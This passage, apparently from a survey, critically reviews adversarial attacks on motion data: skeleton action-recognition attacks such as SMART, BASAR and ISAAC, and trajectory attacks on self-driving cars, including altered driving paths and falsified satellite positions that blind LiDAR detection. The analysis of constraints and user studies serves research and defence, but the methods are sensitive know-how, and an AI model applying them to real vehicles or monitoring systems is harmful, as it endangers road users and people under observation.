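Each viewer saw two pairings for each of 50 movements, one comparing SMART with a reduced version and the other comparing two reduced versions. Viewers preferred SMART, followed by size plus acceleration, size alone, and size plus bone length.

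Adding the acceleration term gave better results than using size alone. This is the paper's most direct evidence that copying acceleration makes movement look more natural, and unlike the drawings in the CIASA paper, it comes from people other than the designers.

Oddly, keeping bone lengths steady on its own made the movement look worse than leaving them unconstrained, yet the full version, with both the bone-length and acceleration terms, beat size plus acceleration. This may be because an attack that has to preserve bone lengths can't move one joint alone and has to swing part of the limb. Without a penalty on acceleration, it may swing the limb back and forth from frame to frame, and a trembling forearm is easier to see than a trembling wrist. Wang and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Their pictures show a different fault, a spine bent into a zigzag in all three reduced versions.

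Wang and colleagues then looked at the pairs in which viewers had chosen SMART over the size-only version and measured how far each version had moved the joints. SMART's movements deviated more from the originals, and the deviations varied more. This is consistent with the idea that an attack that avoids roughness can move joints further before the result looks wrong. Because the pairs were selected by viewers' preference, the analysis doesn't show how the two versions compare in general. But this selection would probably favour pairs in which SMART had changed the motion little, and SMART had still changed it more.

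Part of SMART's advantage may come from where the changes fall. Wang and colleagues found that the faster a joint moved or accelerated in the original, the more the attack displaced it. They took this as a sign that the models rely too much on fast joints. It also means the largest changes are where people would presumably have most trouble seeing them, although SMART's formula does not itself favour those joints.

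### Same label, same movement

In the labelling test, viewers chose the original label over the model's wrong one in 93.32% of trials. The rate was 96.38% on MHAD, a dataset with 11 actions, and 86.77% on HDM05, which has about 60. For the overall rate to be 93.32%, about two thirds of the judgements must have come from MHAD, which has fewer actions to confuse.

The preprint describes some of the failures. The attack made the model classify a hop as a "jump", and some viewers also chose that label. Others confused waving with throwing a ball, or one kind of walking with another. Wang and colleagues blame ambiguous recordings and labels, which is plausible, but having viewers label the same movements before the attack would have settled the question. Either way, the test supports the claim that the attack usually preserves meaning, but a two-label test is lenient, as explained earlier.

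In the strictest test, viewers compared each altered movement side by side with the original. Wang and colleagues also slowed the movements to a third of their speed so that fast kicks and jumps wouldn't hide changes. For 81.9% of altered movements, viewers said nothing had changed (80.83% on HDM05 and 83.97% on MHAD).

Most viewers were close to 100% correct when the two movements were identical, and Wang and colleagues discarded anyone below 80%. So when viewers reported a change, as they did in about 18% of the altered pairs, they mostly weren't guessing. But a viewer who always answered "unchanged" would pass this screening, and the study had no pairs with an obvious change to identify such viewers.

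An unsure viewer is also likely to answer "unchanged", so the 18% here is probably a low estimate of how often a change was visible. The clinicians in the heart-recording study did not have that option, because they had to pick one recording from each pair. Most viewers don't notice SMART's changes most of the time, but the changes are not imperceptible.

### SMART and CIASA at the same success rate

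Wang and colleagues also ran the side-by-side test on two rival attacks, CIASA and IAA. IAA is a general attack on time series that doesn't consider how a body moves. Because bigger changes can fool the model more often, they adjusted the limits of both rivals until all three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of HDM05 movements. They then measured how often viewers took an altered movement for an unchanged one. HRNN, the first model in the table, reads the frames in sequence, and 2s-AGCN, like ST-GCN, treats the body as a graph.

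| Model attacked | SMART | CIASA | IAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 42.22% | 32.22% | 36.67% |
| ST-GCN | 90.00% | 90.00% | 87.5% |
| 2s-AGCN | 80.83% | 49.33% | 35.33% |

SMART did much better than CIASA on 2s-AGCN and equally well on ST-GCN, the model CIASA was designed to attack. On HRNN it scored ten points higher, but viewers noticed more than half of the altered movements from both attacks. According to the preprint, the main viewing tests used movements made to attack 2s-AGCN. The 81.9% therefore comes from one model on which SMART did well, and the same loss with the same weights can produce changes that most viewers notice.

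This comparison seems to have had few viewers. Each session included 30 movements from each attack. If every viewer completed one session, the percentages for the two rival attacks require at least three viewers for HRNN, four for ST-GCN and five for 2s-AGCN. Multiples of those numbers would also fit, but the preprint gives the same main-test results with 37 participants, and the 2021 paper has 41, so only four people may have joined for the comparison. SMART's 80.83% on 2s-AGCN is identical to its HDM05 score in the main test, and Wang and colleagues probably carried it over. With so few viewers, the gap on HRNN could easily be chance, but the gap on 2s-AGCN is too wide for that unless the viewers were unusual.

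Wang and colleagues designed SMART, set up the rival attacks and ran the tests. In 2019 they had written that CIASA's code was unavailable and that its paper gave too little detail to rebuild it. If the 2021 comparison used their own reconstruction, its settings may differ from those Liu and colleagues would have chosen. The smoothness formula, printed without a square, is an obvious possible source of error in a reconstruction. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the rivals' failures to broken dynamics, which makes sense for IAA but is surprising for CIASA, since it penalises acceleration.

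The test also suited SMART's aim better than CIASA's. Wang and colleagues themselves say that CIASA can produce plausible movements but not imperceptible ones, and a side-by-side test against the original measures imperceptibility. Showing viewers one movement at a time and asking whether it was a real recording would have tested plausibility, which CIASA was built for. Splitting the results by type of action would also have helped. The two penalties differ only where the original accelerates, so CIASA should fall furthest behind SMART on jumps and kicks and only slightly behind on quiet gestures.

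The viewing tests left out the noisiest recordings, including the Kinect recordings on which Liu and colleagues had developed CIASA, which makes the tests harder for any attack to pass. But HDM05 and MHAD aren't the cleanest recordings available either. On cleaner ones, Chang and colleagues found in 2026 that SMART's changes show up as incoherent disturbances in acceleration.

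## Skeleton movement: keeping to the range of real human motion

A smoothness penalty does not measure whether a human body could make a movement. Suppose a 25 cm forearm points straight up in one recording and straight out to the side in another, and an attacker averages the two recordings joint by joint. The wrist ends up 12.5 cm above the elbow and 12.5 cm to the side, which shortens the forearm to 17.7 cm. The accelerations are averaged too, so the new movement is never rougher than the rougher of the two recordings. A penalty on acceleration would therefore not penalize the shortened forearm.

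Some attackers require the altered movement to be possible for a human body. They can set anatomical rules, such as constant bone lengths and limits on how far each joint bends. Or they can train a model on recordings of human motion and treat anything that resembles the recordings as natural, as CIASA did for single poses.

### BASAR: repairing the body during the search

*BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) attacks action-recognition models using only the labels they return. Because labels alone provide no gradient to follow, the search starts from a movement that the model already labels differently and moves it towards the original movement x for as long as the label stays wrong.

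Each round begins with a small random step sideways, at right angles to the line that leads to x, which helps the search get around obstacles. The attack weights the joints unequally here, because changes to the spine are easy to see and do little to fool the model. Then it moves the movement a fraction β of the way towards the original:

x′ ← x′ + β(x − x′)

This is a weighted average of two movements, so it distorts bones in the same way as the forearm above. The round therefore ends with a repair, which Diao and colleagues call manifold projection (the manifold is the set of natural poses). It looks for the movement x′ that minimises

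‖x̃ − x′‖ + w · ‖D²x − D²x′‖

where x̃ is the unrepaired movement and w is a weight. Every bone must keep its original length and every joint angle must stay within human limits. In practice, the attack converts the joint positions to angles, adjusts the angles, and converts them back. Describing a skeleton by its angles keeps the bone lengths fixed automatically.

The second term is SMART's acceleration matching, so BASAR keeps smoothing and adds anatomical rules. It needs both because those rules apply to one pose at a time, so they would allow a body to switch instantly from one possible pose to another or hang motionless in mid-air.

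Sometimes the repaired movement no longer fools the model. The attack then moves back along the straight line from the repaired movement to the unrepaired one until the model mislabels it again. The result is another average, so it can break the bone lengths that the repair restored. This probably explains why the share of movements that obeyed all the rules varied so much between models. The table shows results on HDM05, with deviations measured against the original movement.

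| Model and version | Acceleration deviation | Angular acceleration deviation | Bone-length deviation | Obeyed all the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN, projected | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00% | 99.55% |
| ST-GCN, unprojected | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.66% | 0% |
| MS-G3D, projected | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1.78% | 0.13% |
| MS-G3D, unprojected | 0.09 | 0.82 | 1.81% | 0% |
| SGN, projected | 1.92 | 6.70 | 9.60% | 60.52% |
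| SGN, unprojected | 2.00 | 14.36 | 39.64% | 0% |

All of these attacks succeeded, as did an attack designed for images that Diao and colleagues ran for comparison. On noisier recordings, the image attack changed bone lengths by 235% against ST-GCN and 912% against MS-G3D, and they report that the result no longer looked like a skeleton.

### Projected against unprojected movements

Diao and colleagues recruited 50 people, mostly men under 30. In the naturalness test, viewers watched 60 pairs, each with one projected and one unprojected movement, and chose the more natural one or said they could not tell. They judged 85% of the projected movements more natural. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, the extended version of the paper, gives the full procedure.

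Viewers strongly preferred the projected versions even though, on ST-GCN and MS-G3D, projection made the joints' positions and accelerations deviate more from the original. An attacker who ranked the versions by these two quantities, the ones in SMART's motion term, would have picked those that viewers liked less. The deviation in angular acceleration did match the viewers' preference, since projection reduced it by between 40% and 68%. People may judge a limb more by how it turns about its joint than by the path of its end.

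The test can't show which part of the projection mattered, because the anatomical rules and the acceleration matching were applied together. On MS-G3D, which supplied a third of the pairs, hardly any projected movements obeyed all the rules, and bone lengths barely improved. If viewers preferred the projected versions there too, the acceleration matching may have contributed more to that preference than the anatomical rules.

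In the labelling test, viewers chose the original label over the model's wrong one in 79.64% of trials. The rate was 88% for ST-GCN, 83% for MS-G3D and 67% for SGN. If viewers were always right about movements they recognised and guessed on the rest, they recognised only about 35% of the movements made to fool SGN. SGN was the hardest model to fool, and on average the attack had to move the joints almost 90 times as far from the original as for ST-GCN. Even so, 61% of the movements made to fool SGN obeyed all the anatomical rules. A movement can be anatomically possible and still show a different action, so these rules do little to preserve meaning. Diao and colleagues say that the movements made to fool SGN look natural and would probably fool someone who saw them alone, but not someone who could compare them with the original.

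In the side-by-side test against the original, viewers saw no difference in 94.63% of projected movements and 84.69% of unprojected ones. The main reported figure of 89.90% seems to pool the two, since it lies between them. Diao and colleagues compare it with SMART's 80.83%, but SMART got that score on a different model, 2s-AGCN, and had scored 90% on ST-GCN. Their side-by-side test used only ST-GCN and MS-G3D, leaving out SGN, where the changes were largest.

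The extended paper also contains some indirect evidence, since training a model on projected movements should improve its accuracy on unaltered recordings if those movements resemble real ones. Adding projected movements to the training data raised ST-GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 90.0%, whereas adding unprojected ones lowered it to 85.5%. SGN's accuracy rose slightly with projected movements and stayed level with unprojected ones. MS-G3D's accuracy, however, fell by 0.8 points with projected movements and did not change with unprojected ones.

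### A physical constraint that still shook

BASAR enforces bone lengths as a hard rule during its repair. *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses penalties instead. Its targets are models that predict a person's next poses from 0.4 or 2 seconds of observed motion. A robot arm working beside people might use such a model to keep out of their way.

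Duan and colleagues argue from Newton's second law that forces on a body don't change suddenly, so velocity and acceleration should change smoothly. Their temporal penalty adds the deviation in velocity to the deviation in acceleration, which makes it a smoothness penalty on δ. Their bone penalty is

L_BL = BL(x) − BL(x′)

where BL adds up the lengths of all bones in all frames. Because it compares totals, a forearm that grows by 5 cm cancels a shin that shrinks by 5 cm. As printed, without an absolute value, it even rewards an attacker for lengthening the bones, since that makes the penalty negative. The code presumably uses the size of the difference, but the cancelling would remain.

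They also capped the change to each coordinate at 1% to 5% of the shortest side of a box drawn around the body. For a 30 cm side, the cap would be 3 mm to 1.5 cm. On the most widely used dataset, the models' prediction errors rose by at least 31% even under the smallest cap.

Duan and colleagues found the altered poses hard to tell from the originals in still pictures, but the change was easier to notice in an animation, where they write that the perturbed motion "looks like shaking". This comes from their own viewing, and they had no reason to exaggerate it. Their search starts from random noise and moves every coordinate by a full step in each round, so the penalty may have been too weak to remove all of that noise. Their experience is also a reason not to judge movement from printed frames, as Koren and colleagues and the CIASA paper did to support their smoothness terms.

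### ISAAC: what 80 crowd workers answered

*Bones of Contention* presents ISAAC-K, an attack that alters only the joints that matter most to a classifier, 18 out of 25 in 3D recordings. Bones may change length by up to 10%. To stop the skeleton from flickering, the attack compares the perturbation in each frame with the one in the frame before, and blends in the earlier one if the two point in different directions:

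new δ(t) = λ · δ(t−1) + (1 − λ) · δ(t), with λ = exp(−10 · c)

Here c is 1 if the two perturbations point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. Before these corrections, the search moves every chosen coordinate up or down by the same distance. If no coordinate changes direction between two frames, c is 1 and λ is almost zero. If half of them reverse, c is 0.5 and λ is still only 0.7%, so the reversals are barely corrected. If nine tenths reverse, λ reaches 37%. The rule therefore corrects only near-total reversals and allows a lot of shaking short of that.

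The study with people tested the finished attack on 80 Mechanical Turk workers in three tasks, but it did not compare movements made with and without this rule. In the labelling task, 92.5% chose the original label over the wrong one. The workers also labelled ten unaltered movements, but the paper gives no score for those, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 7.5% comes from ambiguous recordings.

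In the rating task, a Mann-Whitney test comparing the naturalness scores of altered and unaltered movements gave p = 0.08, and *Bones of Contention* concludes that the attack "maintains sensory comfort well". Like the p = 0.07 for the StyleFool videos, this does not show that the two kinds look equally natural. The size of the difference it corresponds to depends on what the test compared. If it compared all 2,400 possible ratings of each kind, the difference is tiny, with an unaltered movement outscoring an altered one about 51.5% of the time (counting ties as half). If it compared the average scores of 30 movements of each kind, that figure is about 63%, a noticeable difference. The paper does not state which it compared. Reporting the average difference with its margin of error would have shown how large the difference could be.

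The third task showed workers two movements, one altered and one not, and asked which was real. According to the paper, 32.19% of the subjects could tell correctly, "which is lower than random guessing". That can't be a share of the 80 people, since it would mean 25.75 of them. It could be a share of answers, since 103 correct out of 320 rounds to 32.19%, which would fit four pairs per person.

If there were only two possible answers, this is a bad result for the attack, because the altered movements would be highly plausible but not imperceptible, as explained earlier for scores far below 50%. Guessing would give about 160 correct answers out of 320, and the probability of a score this far from 160 by chance is less than one in a billion. Even if each person's four answers counted as one, a result this far from guessing would happen by chance only about once in several hundred attempts.

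Another possible explanation is that the survey offered answers beyond choosing one of the two clips. Cao led both this study and the StyleFool study, where 32% of answers also named only the real clip, but viewers had further options, such as "unable to judge". If the skeleton survey offered similar options, 32.19% means little without the share who picked only the altered movement. *Bones of Contention* mentions no such options and doesn't report the other answers.

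The ratings also show that the constraints alone don't make a movement natural. When the limit ε went above 0.4, the average rating fell below "neutral", even though the limits on bone length and the rule against reversals still applied. The attack uses ε = 0.4, since larger values added little success. Workers also rated a modified BASAR as much less natural than ISAAC-K, but that comparison is weak because the modification made BASAR search under a kind of limit it wasn't designed for.

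A variant called ISAAC-N does not try to keep the change small. It replaces the legs with those of someone sitting, crouching or kneeling, and leaves the arms and head alone. Depending on the model and the posture, this alone changed the label of 5% to 37% of movements, without any queries to the model. Anyone could see that a standing person is now kneeling, but the action, such as drinking, is still the same. The naturalness test gave p = 0.06, which is slightly stronger evidence of a difference than the 0.08 for ISAAC-K.

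### Learning what real movement looks like

Anatomical rules exclude impossible poses but allow many improbable ones. Chang and colleagues replaced them with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove random noise that has been added to real movements, at strengths from barely visible to overwhelming. From this training, the network learns which way to change any given movement to make it look more like the training data.

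The attack adds noise to the original movement and to the altered copy. It runs one denoising step on each, telling the network that the original has its true label and that the copy has some randomly chosen wrong one. The difference between the two outputs determines how the copy changes next. Chang and colleagues show that this difference combines closeness to the original, a pull towards movements that are common in the training data, and a pull towards the wrong label. (The printed algorithm adds the whole difference to the copy, which would push it away from the original. Subtracting it would reverse the other two effects, so the printed rule can't be quite what they ran.)

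The attack repeats this until the classifier no longer gives the original label. Because it never uses the classifier's gradient, it makes the movement more like a different action rather than searching for quirks of the classifier, so the new label may be correct. Testing this would require viewers to label the altered movements, and Chang and colleagues report no such test.

Chang and colleagues compared the attack with SMART on 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset of 100 styles of human locomotion. One of their measures was FID, which Xu and colleagues computed for images. Here it compares the average and spread of acceleration-based features in two sets of movements. The classifiers had a defence that adds random noise to their inputs, which makes their gradients unreliable. To give SMART a fairer chance, Chang and colleagues ran it again on one classifier with gradients averaged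 over many noise samples. Lower values are better in every row except success.

| Measure | SMART, average of four classifiers | Diffusion attack, average of four | SMART with averaged gradients, one classifier | Diffusion attack, same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 34% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| FID | 206 | 20 | 248 | 19 |
| Bone variation | 4.0 | 3.1 | 32.6 | 2.9 |
| Foot skating | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

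Bone variation measures how much bone lengths change between frames, and foot skating measures how much the feet slide while on the ground. Averaging the gradients raised SMART's success on that classifier from 43% to 81%, but made its bone variation eight times as large. The defence therefore does not fully explain the diffusion attack's advantage. Against SkateFormer, one of the four classifiers, however, SMART had less bone variation and less foot skating than the diffusion attack. FID compares whole sets of movements, so a few grotesque ones among many good ones would hardly affect it, though a viewer would spot them at once.

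The results depend heavily on the choice of model. When Chang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, a simpler kind of generative model, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but bone variation rose from 2.9 to 215. The amount of noise also matters. Using only the lightest noise gave smoother movement but more foot skating, while the heaviest noise gave steadier feet and bones but movement less like the real data. A learned standard of naturalness can therefore be good at preserving fine detail and poor at preserving the body's structure, or the reverse.

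They also tested attackers who cannot access the target classifier and must craft movements on substitute models, including *TASAR* (2024), which was designed for this situation. In its own tests, *TASAR* fooled unseen models 35.5% of the time on average, against about 12% for SMART. It also models how movement changes over time, but to disrupt how the classifier processes continuity, which is not the purpose of a smoothness penalty. In their tests on 100STYLE, *TASAR* did slightly better than SMART, with 46% success against 42% and an FID of 172 against 203. The diffusion attack succeeded 97% of the time with an average FID of 40.

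That average combines an FID of about 20 for two of the classifiers with about 60 for the other two. In this test, the attack checked the target only after it had finished, so the movements should have been similar for all four classifiers. Chang and colleagues don't explain the gap.

In their user study, Chang and colleagues gave people batches of movements with the same label, some altered and some not, and asked them to pick those most likely to have been attacked. This is a sensible test of plausibility, since no one sees an altered movement next to its own original. It also offers some protection against a change of meaning, because a movement that had turned into another style would stand out from its batch. Chang and colleagues report that people found their movements the least perceptible. But they describe the participants only as volunteers of diverse backgrounds without visual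 impairments, and they don't give the number of participants, the size of the batches, or how often people picked untouched movements by mistake in the text. Without that error rate, readers can't tell whether people were detecting the attack or guessing.

### A naturalness score made of smoothness

Chang and colleagues also propose a score for the altered movement alone, which they describe as aligned with human perception:

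naturalness = (1/T) · ∫ J⁗(t) dt, from 0 to T

J is the position of a joint, and J⁗ is its fourth derivative over time. A lower score is meant to indicate more natural movement, on the argument that muscles activate smoothly, so natural movement should be smooth too.

As printed, the formula doesn't measure this, because it has the same flaw as CIASA's printed penalty. The score equals (J‴(T) − J‴(0))/T, so it depends only on the two ends of the recording. For example, a joint that stays still except for a one-frame leap (0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0) has fourth differences of 6, −24, 36, −24 and 6. These add up to zero, so the leap gets a perfect score. The published scores are all positive and are mostly much higher for noisy-looking attacks, so they were presumably calculated with absolute values. With absolute values, the leap scores an average of 19.2.

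Even then, it is another smoothness measure, and a more extreme one than a penalty on acceleration. In the earlier example, at 30 frames a second, the hand that shakes by 1 cm on alternate frames has about 73 times the acceleration of the hand that sways slowly by 5 cm, but nearly 27,000 times its fourth difference. The score would barely change if a limb drifted slowly to the wrong place. One advantage over plain smoothing is that a body in free fall has a fourth derivative of zero, so an attacker gains nothing by flattening the middle of a jump. Sharp kicks and landings still raise the score.

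Chang and colleagues report no comparison between this score and human ratings, so the argument about muscles is the only support for its alignment with perception. They could have used their own user study to test whether people picked out the movements with the worst scores. Until someone does that, the score is best read as a measure of high-frequency jitter. On 100STYLE, the diffusion attack averaged 16 and SMART averaged 111, which is good evidence that SMART's movements contain more jitter.

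### How noisy recordings hide an attack

The score also depends on the quality of the recordings. Suppose a sensor adds a typical jitter of 1 cm to each joint, and an attack independently adds 0.3 cm. Independent jitters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 1.04 cm, an increase of 4%. If the sensor's jitter is only 0.1 cm, the same attack raises the total to 0.32 cm, more than three times the original.

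Chang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On 100STYLE, the naturalness scores of the five attacks they compared ranged from 16 to 276, but on NTU60, which was recorded with Kinect cameras, they ranged only from 396 to 413. Similarly, a basic iterative attack with no constraint on movement had an FID of 166 on 100STYLE but 3.7 on NTU60, better than the diffusion attack's 10.5. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in NTU60, which hides what the attack adds, but that doesn't explain SMART's FID of 433 on the same dataset.

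The same attack can therefore look harmless on one dataset and obvious on another, and researchers disagree about which dataset to use. Diao and colleagues ran their viewing tests on HDM05, where changes are easy to see, and left out NTU60 because a preliminary study had shown that people could hardly tell whether its movements had been attacked. *Bones of Contention* rejected HDM05 as outdated, small and prone to motion-capture errors, and ran its experiments on NTU60 and two other Kinect datasets. Its favourable ratings are therefore weaker evidence that the attacked movements look natural than similar ratings on low-noise recordings would be.

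Noisy recordings have some value because they resemble what some real systems receive. If a care home monitors its residents with a cheap depth camera, anyone checking the skeletons will see trembling joints every day, and an attacker could hide changes to the movement in that trembling. This holds only for that kind of sensor, since a better one would expose the attack.

Noise is a particular problem for learned standards of naturalness. Anatomical rules don't depend on the sensor, but a diffusion model trained on trembling skeletons will learn trembling as part of natural motion. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training future models to separate movement from recording noise.

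## Road vehicles: physical limits in place of human judges

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby vehicles will be in a few seconds. It records each vehicle's position several times a second, and a neural network extends the recent path into the future. An attacker driving one of those vehicles can choose a path that makes the prediction wrong. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that moves within its own lane in a way that makes the network predict a lane change, which causes the self-driving car beside it to brake hard.

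An altered path counts as natural here if it obeys physical rules and could happen in the real world. This requirement is meant to ensure that a real vehicle can drive the path and that the self-driving car does not easily classify it as an anomaly. Neither reason involves a person looking at the path, and none of the attacks in this section comes with a test in which people judged the altered paths.

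The attacker drives only the altered path, so other drivers never see the original, and the useful question is whether the path is plausible.

### Limits taken from the dataset

Zhang and colleagues limit speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes. They compute the mean and standard deviation of each quantity over a dataset, allow no value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and publish the resulting maximums.

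| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along / across (m/s²) | Its rate of change along / across (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 21.1 | 9.9 / 1.9 | 16.8 / 3.2 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.5 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 0.9 |
| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.6 / 0.9 | 3.9 / 1.1 |

They also keep every point within 1 metre of the original path. Lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7, so a car in the middle of its lane has about a metre to spare on each side. The limit is meant to preserve the manoeuvre, so it is a condition on what the path means.

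Within these limits, the attack raised the average prediction error by 167% and the error at the last predicted moment by 150%, averaged over ten combinations of model and dataset. On Apolloscape, the attack raised these errors by 86% and 80% with a maximum deviation of only 20 centimetres.

Plain smoothing flattens a jump, but a cap gives an attacker no reason to soften genuine braking. However, a cap doesn't penalise roughness below the limit. Apolloscape has two positions per second. If one position of a steadily moving car shifts forward by 70 centimetres, the car has to speed up at 2.8 m/s², brake at 5.6 m/s² and speed up again, and the path still satisfies every limit in the table. The nuScenes limits allow a shift of only about 16 centimetres, so whether a path counts as natural depends on which recordings the limits were calculated from.

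Attackers used this freedom. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the altered paths often changed acceleration, and built a detector that flags any path whose acceleration varies too much. It caught 88% of altered paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones, which supports their argument that some normal driving has the same pattern. Still, a simple smoothness statistic separated most of the altered paths from most of the real ones, so the limits only partly achieved the second aim.

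### Searching over the controls

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind StyleFool) changed what the attacker searches over. In *AdvDO* (2022), the attack adjusts the vehicle's controls, and the positions follow from them. The controls are the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. A standard simplification called the kinematic bicycle model turns them into a path:

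v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) · Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t) · κ(t) · Δt

Here v is the speed, θ the heading and Δt the time between steps. The vehicle moves in the direction it is heading at each step, so it cannot slide sideways. Extreme enough controls could still produce any rough path, so the attack also keeps a and κ within limits for real vehicles. These limits make the path smooth almost automatically. At ten steps a second, an acceleration that flips between +2 and −2 m/s² at every step shakes the car's position by only about 5 millimetres.

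Recordings with only two positions per second are too sparse to estimate the controls. The first stage therefore fills in a dense path that passes through the recorded points and stays within the vehicle's limits. The second stage alters the controls of that path, with extra terms for staying close to the original and avoiding collisions.

Cao and colleagues criticise limits based on dataset statistics as too coarse, because the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. This is not quite fair to Zhang's method, whose three-standard-deviation rule gives 2.6 m/s² for the same dataset. Cao's point about turning is stronger. Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature, so at 1 m/s a limit of 0.9 m/s² allows a turning radius of about 1.1 metres, far too tight for a car. In Cao's tests, 9% to 19% of the paths from Zhang's attack broke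 the curvature limit, and none from Cao's own attack did.

They also gave Zhang's attack realistic vehicle limits, after which it raised the average prediction error by at most 3%, compared with 21% to 35% before. Drivable paths can still cause large errors, since the main version of AdvDO raised the error by 70% to 85% without breaking the limits. Zhang's attack probably failed under the limits because it shrinks the whole perturbation until no point breaks them, so one bad point can cancel a promising path.

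Cao and colleagues support their claim of realism with drawings and a score for the altered vehicle's influence on other vehicles' plans. The score changed by 1.1 to 1.3 under their attack and by 2.3 under Zhang's. The smaller change is some evidence that the vehicle's role in traffic stayed the same, but a path can look strange without affecting anyone's plans.

### A polynomial added to a false position

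Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, attacked the self-driving car's estimate of its own path. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with rotating lasers. If the sensor turns 20 times a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 metres during each turn. Software corrects for this movement using the car's estimated position, which depends partly on satellite signals. An attacker who slightly falsifies those signals can distort the corrected picture enough that the car fails to detect other vehicles.

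To make the false path smooth, they wrote the change in position as a third-order polynomial of time, with a limit of 10 centimetres:

δ(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³

The attacker chooses only the coefficients, so the position cannot jump at one instant and return at the next. This constraint weakened the attack only slightly. The detector's precision on the easiest cars fell from 47.4 to 12.5, compared with 11.7 when the attacker could choose every position separately. The two versions of the attack lowered a second detector's score from 35.4 to 20.7 and 20.6, respectively. Adding an ordinary smoothness penalty to the full attack reduced the measured variation only from 0.18 to 0.17.

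A car cannot necessarily follow a smooth polynomial path. A cubic limited to 10 centimetres either way can swing from one limit to the other three times. Over the half second that Li, Wen and colleagues assume for one turn of the sensor, the most extreme such curve reaches an acceleration of about 38 m/s², which no car could manage. The car does not have to drive this path, which exists only as an error in its position estimate, but the software that combines satellite signals with its other sensors would have to accept it. Li, Wen and colleagues call the attack highly imperceptible, especially in the LiDAR picture, but they base this on example images and did not ask viewers.

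### Steering back to the true path

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) first searches for a harmful path with only the 1-metre limit, then has a simulated driver follow it. The driver steers towards a point some distance ahead, a method called pure pursuit. The rate at which the curvature can change is capped, as it would be with a real steering wheel. The target path ends at the first position of the vehicle's true future, so the altered stretch joins what comes next.

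The aiming distance p is twice the average speed v, in effect two seconds ahead. Reaching a point ϑ metres to the side at that distance requires a curvature κ of 2ϑ/p². With p = 2v, the sideways acceleration v²κ is ϑ/2, so the steering stays gentle at any speed. A point 1 metre to the side, for example, requires 0.5 m/s².

Accelerations stayed below 1.8 m/s² in all of Yin and colleagues' scenarios, whereas about 10% of the paths from Zhang's attack exceeded 6 m/s². The published nuScenes limits should rule out accelerations that high, so the comparison may include Apolloscape or use other limits. SA-Attack raised the average prediction error by 120% and the final error by 82%. Yin and colleagues describe the result as "polite driving behaviors", which is a claim about how other people would see the path, but their evidence is the accelerations and some drawings.

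The method may also remove real braking. Yin and colleagues take the final positions at equal intervals from the reconstructed path. If that means equal distances, the car appears to travel at a constant speed. A car that slowed from 10 to 4 m/s over two seconds would then seem to travel at 7 m/s and drop abruptly to 4 m/s when the true future begins. This is the same problem as the flattened jump, and part of the prediction error would come from the missing braking.

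### A past that rules out the recorded future

Researchers usually measure the attack's success by comparing the prediction with the vehicle's recorded future path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object that the altered vehicle may no longer be able to follow that path. Suppose a recorded car turns left at 6 m/s on a radius of 9 metres, which needs a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If the attack makes it arrive at 7.9 m/s, the same turn needs 6.9 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres. If the network then predicts that the car will go straight on, it may well be right, yet researchers using this measure would count the attack as successful.

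To fix this, they alter the controls of both the past and the future and limit both. Acceleration may change by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, and the resulting values are also capped. A penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the distance from the original path in metres, grows without limit as d approaches 0.9. For the future, d measures only the distance from the recorded route, so the car may run early or late but must make the same turn.

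The test used 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, recorded ten times a second. The model received 1.2 seconds of past motion and predicted the next 1.2 seconds.

| What the attack alters and limits | Average prediction error (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original paths) | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Positions, with a distance limit only | 4.05 | 53.4 |
| Positions, with Zhang's type of limits | 3.07 | 49.4 |
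| Controls, with limits on the past | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| Controls, with limits on past and future | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The first two attacks produced paths that no car could drive. This happens easily at a high frame rate, because moving one position by 10 centimetres requires an acceleration of 20 m/s² at ten frames a second but only 0.8 m/s² at two. Zhang's limits did little because the simulator data include collisions, whose extreme accelerations widened the permitted range. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limits that adapt to each recording.

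Their claim that earlier attacks ignored the future is too broad. Zhang and colleagues included three true positions on either side of the altered stretch when they checked their limits, and SA-Attack steers towards the true future. One version of AdvDO keeps the vehicle's present state as recorded, so the recorded future should remain drivable. That version raised the average error by 15% to 32%, far less than the main version did. Even so, limiting the future can make a large difference. In the last two rows of the table, it cut the error by three quarters, although the altered paths still roughly doubled the original error.

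A drivable attack can still be strong. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, used the constrained attack on recordings from German roundabouts. With a limit of 25 centimetres, the error of one model, Trajectron++, rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, while another model's error rose only from 0.54 to 0.66. Averaging the predictions for 20 randomly disturbed copies of each path cut Trajectron++'s error under attack to 1.41 metres, and to 0.49 when they also trained it on paths with disturbed controls. This defence raised the error on unaltered paths, to 0.38 metres in the trained version.

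### Attacks that drop the vehicle limits

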